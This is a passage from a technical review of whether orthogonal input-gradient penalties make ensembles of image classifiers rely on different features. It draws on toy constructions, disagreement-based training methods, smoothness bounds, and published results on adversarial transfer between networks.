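| Red-left detector | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Green-right detector | (0, 0, 0, −1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The position and colour models both use all four inputs, yet their gradients are orthogonal, so the penalty can separate two properties even when the models share pixels. The two detectors also have orthogonal gradients, and they share no inputs, but the output of each depends on both colour and position. For example, changing the colour of a red dot on the left, or moving it, turns the red-left detector's answer negative.

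An intervention test can distinguish these pairs. When colour predicts the label and position is random, the colour model has 100% accuracy, the position model has 50% and each detector has 75%. When only position predicts the label, the detectors again have 75%.

*Agree to Disagree* tests cues that share pixels, but with a different method from the gradient penalty. Pagliardini and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, where each digit always had its own colour. An ordinary network got 12.3% accuracy on digits with random colours, close to the 10% expected from guessing. They then trained a second network to disagree with the first on unlabelled digits in random colours, and it got 90.2%. So a pair of networks can separate colour from shape, at least when given extra images in which the two vary independently. The gradient penalty does not use such images.

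*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) provides a more general test for cues that may share pixels. In the training set, several cues, such as the shape and colour of a simple object, all predict the label. Each cue has its own test set, where only that cue still predicts the label. The same procedure works on photographs of faces with known age, gender and ethnicity.

Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, applied this test to groups of 100 networks. Their first dataset contained simple objects whose colour, orientation, size and shape all predicted the label. Without a diversity term, all 100 networks relied on colour. The researchers then rewarded the networks for disagreeing on unlabelled images in which these features no longer matched, using five different measures of disagreement. At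 most 16% of the networks stopped relying mainly on colour. On faces, where networks trained without the diversity term all relied on ethnicity, up to 38% switched to gender or age.

The real change may be even smaller than these numbers, because Scimeca and colleagues counted a network as using whichever cue gave it the highest accuracy. A network that had become poor at everything could still count as using shape. Average accuracy on the original kind of data fell from 100% to between 73% and 92%, depending on the method, while the whole group's accuracy on the neglected cues rose by only 3 to 8 percentage points.

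None of the five methods was a gradient penalty, so the experiment does not measure how well orthogonality would have worked. Scimeca and colleagues, including Teney, write that methods based on input gradients may be at a disadvantage when different features occupy the same area of the image. The dot example supports this, because the penalty does not favour the colour and position models over the two detectors.

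### Weaker tests, from least to most informative

Intervention tests need data in which researchers can control each property separately. Without such data, researchers rely on weaker evidence. The main kinds, from least to most informative, are the cosine between gradients, saliency maps, differences in errors, expert judgement, and accuracy on shifted data.

After training with the penalty, a low cosine between gradients mostly confirms that the training worked, so using it as evidence of different features would be circular. Two models can also have a low cosine and make identical predictions. For example, a model could output 3x₂ + 100 when the shape value x₁ is positive and 3x₂ − 100 when it is negative, with a steep slope joining the two near zero. At the training inputs, its gradient is (0, 3), the same as the sky model's and orthogonal to the shape model's. But for ordinary values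 of x₂, the sign of its output, which determines its prediction, depends only on the shape.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that for any binary classifier, there is another that gives the same label everywhere but has the gradients of an almost arbitrary function outside a thin band around the decision boundary. In their experiments on a dataset of credit applications, networks with similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most influential inputs, as measured by gradients.

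**Saliency maps.** A saliency map is an image of the gradient's size at each pixel. It is slightly more useful than a single cosine because it shows locations that a person can interpret. On the ordered collages, the maps of different models highlight different tiles, and the intervention tests broadly confirm that the models use different tiles. When properties share pixels, saliency maps can fail completely to distinguish models. For example, the position and colour models above have gradients of size 1 at all four inputs, so their maps are identical.

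Gradient maps can also highlight parts of an image that contain nothing relevant. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) studies images made of blocks, some of which can contain an informative pattern. It proves that, for one kind of ideal classifier, the gradient is equally large on every block that could contain the pattern, including blocks that don't contain it in the given image.

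**Differences in errors or predictions.** These concern what the models do, so they are harder to satisfy with a trick of the gradients. Morwani and colleagues measure "mistake diversity" as

1 − (number of examples both models get wrong) / (number of errors by the more accurate model)

If one model makes 40 errors, the other makes 60, and they share 10 of them, the diversity is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. But two models that rely on the same feature can still make different errors if each has learned it imperfectly.

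Disagreement has a similar weakness. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, point out that a model and its exact opposite disagree on every example although they use the same features, so they minimise the mutual information between predictions instead. Pagliardini and colleagues object that this can also give the wrong answer. Both measures depend on which inputs one tests. In the toy bird example, if the test set contains only street birds and other objects against a blue sky, the shape and sky models always disagree. Either model's answer then determines the other's, so the mutual information is as high as possible even though the models use different features. If all four combinations of shape and sky are equally common, the mutual information between the same two models is zero.

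**Expert judgement.** Experts can connect a pattern in a model to a named concept, which none of the previous tests can do. They can also notice an effect that makes no sense, as the intensive-care clinicians did with creatinine. But they can judge only what they are shown, and in that study they were shown plots of the penalised gradients. The evidence would be stronger if experts examined how predictions respond to realistic changes in a patient, without knowing which models had been trained with the penalty.

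**Accuracy on shifted data.** If the backgrounds change between training and testing, a model that still does well probably relies on something other than the background. This is close to an intervention test, but a natural shift usually changes many properties at once, and a high score does not show which one helped.

Oracle selection, which means reporting the model that scores best on the test data itself, makes the result harder to interpret. If 64 models have an average accuracy of 60% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best will typically get about 62%. If the standard deviation rises to 3 points and the average stays the same, the best will get about 67%. A penalty that only makes accuracy vary more between models would therefore improve the reported score. Teney and colleagues found much greater variation with their penalty on images in different visual styles, with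 both better and worse models than without it.

Teney and colleagues defend oracle selection as a measure of what a perfect selection method could achieve. They argue that training a good model and finding it are separate problems. They also argue that published methods have gone through selection on test data too, because papers that show no improvement tend not to be published. They found that the models that did best on paintings also did better on photographs from another dataset, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the results.

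Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed methods for generalising across visual styles and recommend that every method include a way of selecting its models. Teney and colleagues report that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no existing method that beat ordinary training when access to the test domain was restricted. In their own experiments on photographs of human activities, Teney and colleagues found no reliable way to set the weight of their penalty without using the test set.

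Their defence holds for the claim that the collection contains a better model, but it does not establish that the models use different features. A single accuracy figure on natural images doesn't provide evidence of different features either. The collage test sets do, because each isolates one tile.

### Comparing what two models represent

More recent methods compare the internal features of two models. The simplest give a single score for how similar the models' activations are on the same inputs. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested whether such scores can detect differences in the features that models use. They trained models on data with artificial cues that revealed the label always, sometimes or never. They then checked whether, by each score, models trained with equally reliable cues were more similar to one another than to the other models.

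With a standard image network, 17 of the 24 similarity measures scored at least 0.97, where 1 is perfect. With the language model BERT on film reviews, none scored above 0.64. A measure may therefore work well in one setting and badly in another, and finding out which requires models with known differences. Klabunde and colleagues also warn that two models that behave identically can still differ internally.

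A single score cannot identify the difference either. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) criticizes earlier work for mainly establishing whether vision models overlap, not which properties they share. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) instead compares models one concept at a time. It extracts recurring patterns from each model's activations and examines how strongly each pattern responds to the same images. If one model has a pattern that responds to wings and the other has nothing similar, a person can see what the difference is. The method can compare two networks with completely different designs.

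*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds a shared code for the activations of several vision models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that encodes activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, then reconstructs the activations from that code. Each training step encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model and uses the code to reconstruct the activations of every model. An entry that helps reconstruct the activations of all the models is a candidate for a concept they share. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that such methods only give matching concepts the same index, while each model keeps its own version of the concept.

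These methods can suggest which properties to test, but they cannot replace the intervention, because a network may represent a wing without using it to make its prediction. The problem is greatest when several small classifiers share one feature extractor, as in some of Teney and colleagues' experiments. The extractor gives every classifier the same features, so the classifiers can differ only in how they use them. To find those differences, one would have to change the activation of one concept and see which classifiers' predictions change.

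Another option is to generate the missing images. Scimeca and colleagues trained diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, on data in which the cues always occurred together. When training stopped at the right time, the models generated new combinations, such as a heart in a colour that hearts never had in the training data. The researchers used these images to make networks disagree, but counterfactual images could also serve as a test. For example, one could change the bird in an image, keep the sky, and compare the two models' answers.

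This only works if the generator changes nothing else. For the simple objects, Scimeca and colleagues had a dataset containing every combination, so they trained a nearly perfect classifier on it and used that to count the new combinations in the images. No such dataset exists for real photographs of birds that only appear against a blue sky, and a classifier trained on those photographs might itself mistake the sky for the bird.

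## From one input to a region around it

The penalty compares gradients at the training inputs, but models with different features should differ elsewhere, for example on the bird in the street. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues give a short argument that connects the two. Near a training input x₀, a smooth model is approximately linear:

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + (x − x₀)·∇f(x₀)

Training pushes all the models towards the same output at x₀, so the first term is about the same for each of them. The penalty makes their gradients differ, and so the second terms differ too. For two models,

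f(x) − g(x) ≈ (x − x₀)·(∇f(x₀) − ∇g(x₀))

As x moves away from x₀ in a straight line, this difference grows in proportion to the distance. Teney and colleagues conclude that predictions diverge more the farther inputs are from the training data.

This works for a shape model x₁ and a sky model x₂, which both output 1 for the training bird at (1, 1). The street bird at (1, −1) is a step of (0, −2) away, and the models' gradients differ by (1, −1), so the formula correctly gives a difference of 2 between their outputs. But a step in a direction that raises both inputs equally does not separate the models, so both output 3 at (3, 3).

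The formula is exact here because both models are linear. For other models it holds only close to x₀. Teney and colleagues assume a "nearby" training point, but how close the point must be depends on how quickly the gradients change, which the penalty does not limit.

### Orthogonal gradients, almost equal outputs

Two models can have exactly orthogonal gradients at a training input and still give almost the same output everywhere. Let

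f = x₁

g = x₁ − δ sin((x₁ − a)/δ) + δ sin((x₂ − b)/δ)

The gradient of f is (1, 0). The gradient of g is (1 − cos((x₁ − a)/δ), cos((x₂ − b)/δ)), which equals (0, 1) at the point (a, b), so the squared cosine between the two gradients is zero there. But each sine term stays between −δ and δ, so the two outputs never differ by more than 2δ, or 0.02 when δ = 0.01. In effect, g is a copy of f with tiny ripples, which cancel its slope along x₁ at (a, b) and add a slope along x₂.

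The table shows what happens to each model as x₁ increases from a, with δ = 0.01.

| Increase in x₁ | Change in f | Change in g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000002 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0016 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.005 |

The models are independent over a distance of about δ, and beyond that they move together.

The same trick gives a zero penalty on the whole toy bird dataset. With a = b = 1 and δ = 1/(32π), or just under 0.01, the ripples repeat every 1/16, so the gradients are orthogonal at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1). For the street bird, g outputs 1, the same as the shape model, although from its gradient at the training bird one would expect it to behave like the sky model and output −1. For any other finite dataset, one could add a separate patch of ripples around each training input.

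The gradient of f is constant, whereas the gradient of g changes at a rate of up to 1/δ, or 100 when δ is 0.01. Making the outputs of f and g closer requires sharper ripples in g, which increase its curvature.

### How smoothness extends the guarantee

Smoothness is a bound on how fast a model's gradient can change as the input moves. A model g is β-smooth if its gradients at any two inputs differ by at most β times the distance between them. Suppose that f is linear, that the gradients of f and g are orthogonal at x₀, and that we move in a straight line along the gradient of f:

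1. At the start, the slope of g in this direction is zero, because the gradients are orthogonal.
2. After a distance s, the gradient of g has changed by at most βs, so its slope in this direction is at most βs.
3. Adding up these slopes from 0 to r shows that g changes by at most βr²/2.

If the gradient of f has length 1, f changes by r over the same distance. The change in g is therefore less than a tenth of the change in f when r is below 0.2/β. This limit is only 0.002 for the rippled model, where β is 100. For a model with β = 0.1, the limit is 2, which is how far the toy bird must move for its shape value to change from 1 to −1.

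Trained models meet these conditions only roughly. If the cosine is c instead of zero, the bound on g grows by |c|·‖∇g‖·r. If f is also curved, its change may be less than r. Many networks use ReLU units, which make the output piecewise linear. The gradients of these networks jump where the pieces meet, so strictly no finite β exists for them.

Even perfect smoothness does not ensure that two models use different named features. Mixtures A and B are linear, so β is zero and the guarantee holds at any distance, yet each mixture uses both the shape and the sky.

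### Evidence from adversarial transfer

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to fool a model, and it transfers if it also fools another model. An attack usually follows the gradient of the model it targets. If the two models' gradients stay orthogonal over the distance the attack covers, the other model's output should barely change, so the attack should rarely transfer.

Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, tested this by training pairs of LeNets, a small image network, on the MNIST digits. Eight pairs were trained to have parallel gradients and eight to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs, counting only attacks that would also escape a detector that looks for disagreement between models. The attack could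 change each pixel by up to 1.0, well above the usual 0.3, so in these networks the effect of orthogonality extended beyond the training inputs. However, the comparison leaves out ordinary pairs, so part of the gap may come from training the parallel pairs to be unusually alike.

Adam and colleagues point out that even when attacks transfer poorly between two models with orthogonal gradients, an attacker can alternate between the models until the attack fools both. They saw something similar in a network that randomly switched noise-removing components on and off. Attacks designed for the network without these components succeeded 14.0% of the time, while attacks designed for the random version succeeded 98.4%.

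*TRS* (2021) argues that orthogonality cannot ensure low transfer unless the models are also smooth. It proves an upper bound on the probability that an attack makes two models give the same wrong label, chosen by the attacker:

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either model gives to the attacker's label on an unaltered input. ε is the maximum length of the attack, B is an upper bound on the size of the loss gradients, and S is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients. The bound holds only while the denominator is positive.

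To see how much each part matters, take average losses that sum to 0.1, with ℓ = 4 and ε = B = 1. The bound is then

| β | Parallel gradients (S = 1) | Orthogonal gradients (S = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 7.7% |
| 2 | no bound | 34% |

With these numbers, smoothness has the larger effect. The bound also requires a low cosine at every possible input, but the penalty is computed only at the training inputs. For the rippled model and its plain copy, S is 1, because half a ripple away in x₁ and a quarter of a ripple away in x₂, the gradient of g is (2, 0), which is parallel to that of f. A companion lower bound shows that some transfer is unavoidable between smooth models with sufficiently similar gradients.

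The method in *TRS* penalises both the absolute cosine between loss gradients and the size of the largest gradients found in a small region around each training image. Limiting gradient size is an indirect way to make the models smoother. An ablation compares the full method with the cosine penalty alone and a version that limits gradient size only at the training images. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each ensemble still classified correctly.

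| Attack (largest change per pixel) | Cosine only | Cosine and gradient size at training images | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one step (0.1) | 66.2% | 91.2% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 50 steps (0.1) | 0.0% | 73.4% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, one step (0.02) | 56.1% | 35.8% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 steps (0.01) | 0.0% | 15.7% | 50.5% |

A one-step attack uses the gradient only at the original image, where training applied the penalty, while a 50-step attack recalculates it along the way. The drop from 66.2% to 0.0% suggests that the cosine penalty alone gave no protection against the longer attacks. It doesn't establish that orthogonality weakens with distance, because a boosted ensemble with no gradient penalty fell almost as far, from 70.2% to 1.9%. Longer attacks may simply be stronger. The attacks also move the image farther than the change per pixel suggests. Changing each of MNIST's 784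 pixels by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 2.8, and the smoothness bound grows with the square of that distance.

The ablation attacks whole ensembles, so it does not measure transfer directly. A separate test measured it by attacking one member at a time. Attacks transferred readily between members of ensembles trained with Kariyappa and Qureshi's gradient penalty, but much less between members of the *TRS* ensembles. This supports the argument about smoothness, although the two methods also differ in how they treat opposed gradients.

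Limiting how fast a model's output can change, rather than its gradient, can make attacks transfer more often. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) found that as they tightened this limit on three ResNet-18 networks, each one became harder to fool but attacks transferred more often between them. They suggest that the limit makes the decision boundaries more alike. Part of the reason may be that if two models agree on an image and their outputs change slowly, they cannot differ much nearby. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) uses the extra transfer to make a model forget chosen training examples.

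To counter the effect in ensembles, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues penalise a layer for responding to the directions that the matching layer of another model amplifies most. This makes the layers' operations orthogonal, rather than the models' input gradients. On CIFAR-10, they attacked ensembles of three ResNet-18s with images designed to fool separately trained models. Accuracy was 30.8% with *TRS* alone and 41.5% with both the limit and the layer penalty added. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.4% to 92.7%. The two methods seem complementary, which would be surprising if orthogonal input gradients had already made the models fully different.

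### Low transfer and nameable features

Low transfer is evidence that two models respond differently over a finite distance, at least in the directions the attack takes. It shows more than a low cosine at the training inputs can, but it does not identify the features each model uses. For example, an attack on mixture A can start at the training bird and move against A's gradient. After a distance of 1.4, it reaches (0.16, −0.12), where A's output has fallen from 7 to 0 and B's is still 1. A slightly longer step flips A's prediction but not B's, so the attack does not transfer, even though both models use the shape and the sky.

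High transfer can be just as misleading. In the two-pixel example, an attack that darkens the image to fool the brightness model also lowers the output of the left-pixel model, even though the two models measure different properties. An attacker who targets both models can also fool a pair that shares no features. For example, moving the toy bird to (−0.1, −0.1) fools both the shape model and the sky model.

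Another reason attacks on real images are a poor test of nameable features is that they usually look like faint noise and leave every property a person would name unchanged. The models may therefore differ only in their use of patterns that people cannot see. In the LeNet experiment, both networks in every pair learned to read the same digits, and the transfer rates give no evidence that perpendicular pairs used different strokes or shapes to do so.

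### Disagreement on unlabelled inputs

Instead of comparing gradients, one can ask two models to give different answers on inputs some distance from the training data. Pagliardini and colleagues did this with the coloured digits. In their method, D-BAT (for "diversity by disagreement training"), the second model learns to fit the training labels while minimising

−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁))

on unlabelled images, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the models give to the same class. If both are 0.9, the penalty is about 1.71. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, it falls to about 0.20.

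They prove that this separates two features under a strong condition. Suppose colour and shape each take two values and always match in training, and the first model uses only colour. If the unlabelled images cover the combinations missing from training, the second model must use only shape. In the bird example, the unlabelled images would show birds on streets and other objects against the sky. A model that always disagrees with the sky model on these images must give the same answers as the shape model.

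Pagliardini and colleagues suspected that orthogonal gradients can encode identical information, and the rippled model and its plain copy are an exact example. D-BAT would detect this pair because the two models agree on every street bird.

Distance alone is not enough. They also tried a version without unlabelled data, which searched a small region around each training input for a point where the models disagreed. It worked on a two-dimensional toy problem, but they report that it fails for deep networks with high-dimensional inputs, because these networks are so sensitive to tiny changes that the search nearly always finds a point of disagreement, whatever features the models use. The unlabelled images help because the features themselves vary from image to image.

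The results therefore depend on which unlabelled images are available. On pairs of MNIST digits and clothing photographs, an ordinary model scored 52.9% when only the clothing predicted the label. D-BAT raised this to 94.8% with unlabelled images from the test distribution, and to 89.0% with images of other kinds of clothing. When the photographs showed cars and trucks instead, the ordinary model scored 50.0%. D-BAT raised this to 73.3% with images from the test distribution, but only to 58.0% with images of other things.

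D-BAT also has a loophole similar to the ripples. If the unlabelled images are easy to distinguish from the training images, the second model can keep using the first model's feature and reverse its answer whenever it recognises an unlabelled image. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that a bad choice of unlabelled images can create a new shortcut in this way.

Lee and colleagues call their mutual-information method DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate". It trains several small classifiers on a shared feature extractor and makes their predictions on unlabelled images statistically independent. It then chooses among the classifiers using labels for the few images where they disagree most.

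Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that D-BAT and DivDis need different unlabelled data. The researchers varied how often the shortcut feature gave the right answer on the unlabelled images. D-BAT did best when the shortcut was always wrong, and DivDis did best when it was right half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these values.

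The toy shape and sky models fit this pattern because they always disagree in the first case and are independent in the second. With the wrong data, a method can even favour a mixture of the two features. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, a version of DivDis learns an equal blend of them when the shortcut is always wrong. Someone with unlabelled photographs would rarely know how often the shortcut holds in them.

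They also prove that disagreement does not guarantee a useful model. Suppose four unlabelled photographs all show birds, so the correct answers are 1111. Seven models could answer 0000, 1010, 0101, 1100, 0011, 1001 and 0110. Any two of them agree on at most half of the photographs, yet none gets more than half right. In general, there can be 2n − 1 such models for n unlabelled images. Something else must steer training towards sensible rules, and much of that steering seems to come from the choice of network. With one set of unlabelled images, D-BAT reached 89.2% with a simple fully connected network and 56.7% with a ResNet-18. With another set and the same training data, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. Training more models did not help, whereas it did with the gradient penalty on the collages.

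Benoit and colleagues report that disagreement-based methods outperform input-gradient methods by a large margin when a shortcut predicts the label almost perfectly. The comparison is somewhat uneven because only the disagreement methods use extra images.

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) makes these images from the training set itself, by blurring about 30% of each training batch. Several classifiers on one network learn to label the clear images correctly and to disagree on the blurred ones. The method aims to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and disagreement on blurred images may be enough for that. It would help less with separating the bird from the sky, because a blurred photograph still shows the bird against the same background.

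## Why gradients in high dimension are often nearly orthogonal anyway

The rippled model needed careful construction to make its gradient orthogonal to that of a near copy, but with images, gradients can be nearly orthogonal without any construction or penalty. An image has thousands of inputs, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. Interpreting a low cosine therefore requires knowing how low it would have been without either.

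### The cosine of two random directions

Choose two directions at random in a space of D dimensions. Rotating the whole space does not change the angle between them, so we can rotate it until the first direction lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate, u₁, of the second direction. Since that direction has length 1,

u₁² + u₂² + … + u_D² = 1

No axis is special, so each of these D terms has the same average. The averages sum to 1, so the mean squared cosine is exactly 1/D. Its square root, 1/√D, is the typical size of the cosine, which is negative as often as positive.

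| Input | D | Mean squared cosine | Typical cosine | Typical distance from a right angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere table | 34 | 0.029 | 0.17 | 9.9° |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.0013 | 0.036 | 2.0° |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 0.00033 | 0.018 | 1.0° |
| ImageNet photograph (224 by 224 pixels) | 150,528 | 0.0000066 | 0.0026 | 0.15° |

The limit of D locally independent models applies only when their gradients are exactly orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most 2·exp(−Dt²/2). N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds t is less than N²·exp(−Dt²/2). That probability is below 1 when N is at most exp(Dt²/4), so at least that many nearly orthogonal directions must exist. This number grows exponentially with D. For CIFAR-10 images, about 20 trillion directions can have pairwise squared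 cosines of at most 0.04. A very large group of models can therefore have a low penalty, regardless of how many distinct features the data contains.

### A shared response hidden by noise

Two models can also respond identically to the one change that matters and still have nearly orthogonal gradients. Let s be a direction of length 1 in input space, and let the gradients of f and g be

∇f = s + n₁

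∇g = s + n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are independent random vectors, each with 99 times the squared length of s. In high dimension, n₁ and n₂ are nearly orthogonal to s and to each other, so we can treat those dot products as zero. Each gradient then has a squared length of 1 + 99 = 100, and the dot product of the two gradients is 1. The cosine is 1/(10 · 10) = 0.01.

The table shows what happens to the two outputs after a step of length 0.1 from a CIFAR-10 photograph.

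| Direction of the step | Change in f | Change in g |
|---|---|---|
| Along s | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Along the gradient of f | 1 | 0.01 |
| Random | about 0.018 either way | about 0.018 either way, almost unrelated to f |

These models are almost independent by the definition of local independence, since their responses to tiny random changes have a correlation of only 0.01. But suppose s is the change that makes a shape more bird-like, and the noise vectors are patterns of static that never vary in photographs. On photographs, both models then use only the shape.

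The example still works if the gradients are exactly orthogonal. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that up to 1/α² mutually orthogonal directions can each have a cosine of α with the same vector, provided the space has that many dimensions. This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because the squared cosines between one vector and a set of orthogonal directions sum to at most 1. Each gradient in the example has a cosine of 0.1 with s, so a hundred models could have exactly orthogonal gradients and all respond in the same way along s.

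### Five ordinary ImageNet models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, measured the gradients of five publicly available ImageNet classifiers. Three were ResNets of different depths, and the others were VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, two other standard image networks. Nobody had trained any of them to differ from the rest. These are the average cosines over 100 photographs that all five classified correctly:

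| | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.04 | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 0.03 | | |
| VGG-16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | |
| GoogLeNet | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Liu and colleagues describe the gradients as almost orthogonal. For small random changes, a cosine of 0.04 means the two models' responses share only about 0.0008 nats of mutual information.

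They then altered each photograph to fool one model and tested it on the others. The attacks were non-targeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. The changes had a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The table gives each model's accuracy on photographs altered to fool one of the other four and, for comparison, on photographs with random noise of about the same size.

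| Model tested | Random noise | One step along another model's gradient | 100-step attack on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 83% | 19–25% | 19–39% |
| ResNet-101 | 86% | 13–25% | 13–38% |
| ResNet-50 | 78% | 11–17% | 17–34% |
| VGG-16 | 74% | 19–25% | 19–21% |
| GoogLeNet | 67% | 7–14% | 5–18% |

A step along one model's gradient thus harmed the other models far more than a random step of the same length, even though their gradients were nearly perpendicular to the first model's gradient.

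The attacks transfer despite nearly orthogonal gradients partly because the step is long. A change of 23 in each of 150,528 inputs moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 8,900. At a cosine of 0.02, that moves it about 180 along the second model's gradient, compared with about 23 for random noise. The gradients also change over such a distance, so their cosine at the starting point describes only the beginning of the path. When Liu and colleagues used much smaller changes, of about 1.2 to 1.6 per pixel, the attacks hardly transferred, and the other models still classified 84% to 100% of the photographs correctly.

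The models' decision boundaries also nearly coincided for a photograph of an anemone fish. Liu and colleagues varied the image along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction orthogonal to it, and plotted where each of five models stopped classifying it correctly. All five misclassified the image after a smaller change along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction.

This was only one photograph, but Tramèr and colleagues found something similar across the MNIST test set. Along an attack direction, one neural network's boundary lay 1.64 from the digit on average, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. In most of their comparisons, which also included simpler kinds of model, the boundaries were closer to each other than to the digit, even along random directions.

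Liu and colleagues' results with targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, also fit the idea of a shared response under different noise. An attack built against one model made another model give the chosen label at most 4% of the time. When they built the attack against four models at once, a fifth gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the photographs. The combined attack probably transferred better because combining the models' gradients strengthens what they share relative to what is peculiar to each.

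These results don't identify which features the five models use. When two models were both fooled by an attack on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, out of 999 possible wrong labels. This suggests that the models misread the image in a similar way, although some of the agreement may only reflect how heavily altered photographs look, since one common wrong label was "jigsaw puzzle". The experiment does show that models with nearly orthogonal gradients can behave similarly over a substantial distance.

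### Trained gradients are not random directions

The 1/√D rule describes random directions, but the gradients of trained models are not random. The contrast is clearest in tabular data, where the ordinary ensembles of Ross and colleagues had average squared cosines of 0.8 to 1. For the ionosphere data, which has 34 inputs, random directions would average 0.03.

Image models with the same design can have correlated gradients too. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*, trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Without any penalty, the average cosine between their gradients was 0.38 for VGG-11, 0.13 for ResNet-20 and 0.15 for ResNet-32, which is 7 to 21 times the typical value for random vectors. They also report 0.52 for VGG-16 on ImageNet, but those networks shared pretrained layers and differed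 mainly in their last layers, so their gradients were bound to be similar.

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much of a gradient stays the same when a network is retrained. They trained 30 copies of each network and averaged their gradients at each image. The average is the signal, and the differences between copies are the noise. Dividing the length of the signal by the overall size of the noise gives a signal-to-noise ratio, R. Since two copies share the signal but not the noise, the expected cosine between them is about

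R² / (1 + R²)

In the example with s, R is 1/√99, or about 0.1, and the formula gives 0.01 again. For real networks, Woerl and colleagues found ratios of 0.44 to 0.59, which imply cosines of about 0.16 to 0.26. The noise was therefore larger than the signal, but by a much smaller factor than in the example.

| Networks | Data | Typical random cosine | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 pairs (Jalwana and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.018 | 0.38 |
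| ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 pairs (Jalwana and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.018 | 0.13–0.15 |
| VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101 copies (Woerl and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.018 | 0.16–0.24, implied |
| The same three designs (Woerl and colleagues) | Ten ImageNet classes, 128 by 128 pixels | 0.0045 | 0.16–0.26, implied |
| Five different networks (Liu and colleagues) | ImageNet | 0.0026 | 0.01–0.04 |

It is hard to say why the last row is so much lower, because the studies differ in the networks, the number of classes and the output whose gradient they took. Depth seems to matter, since Woerl and colleagues found that on small pictures of clothing, each added layer made gradients noisier, while wider layers made them less noisy. Purely linear networks had by far the least noisy gradients. Small, shallow networks on simple images may therefore have quite similar gradients, which an orthogonality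 penalty could make less similar.

The training method also matters. When Woerl and colleagues retrained ResNet18 with plain stochastic gradient descent, the ratio rose from 0.59 to 0.79, which implies a cosine of about 0.38 instead of 0.26.

Some of what they call noise may be a real difference in features. After viewing many gradient maps and related saliency maps, they suggest that the networks partly focus on different features of the same class, with some background noise. A low cosine between two copies' gradients could therefore come from different features or from noise, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which.

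### Where the noise comes from

Several studies of single networks help explain these low cosines. *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes maps of raw input gradients as visually noisy and only roughly related to the regions a person would consider meaningful. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that tiny changes to an image can alter a deep network's gradient erratically, even when the image looks the same and its predicted class does not change.

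*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) found that as ordinary networks get deeper, their gradients at nearby inputs become less correlated. At 50 layers, the gradients were indistinguishable from white noise. ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, kept some correlation. If one network's gradient can change this much between neighbouring inputs, a low cosine between two networks' gradients at the same input is not surprising.

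*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* compared gradients before and after training and found no correlation between them, so the noise is not simply left over from the random starting weights. But when Woerl and colleagues gave every copy of a network the same starting weights, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83. The starting weights therefore seem to influence which solution training reaches.

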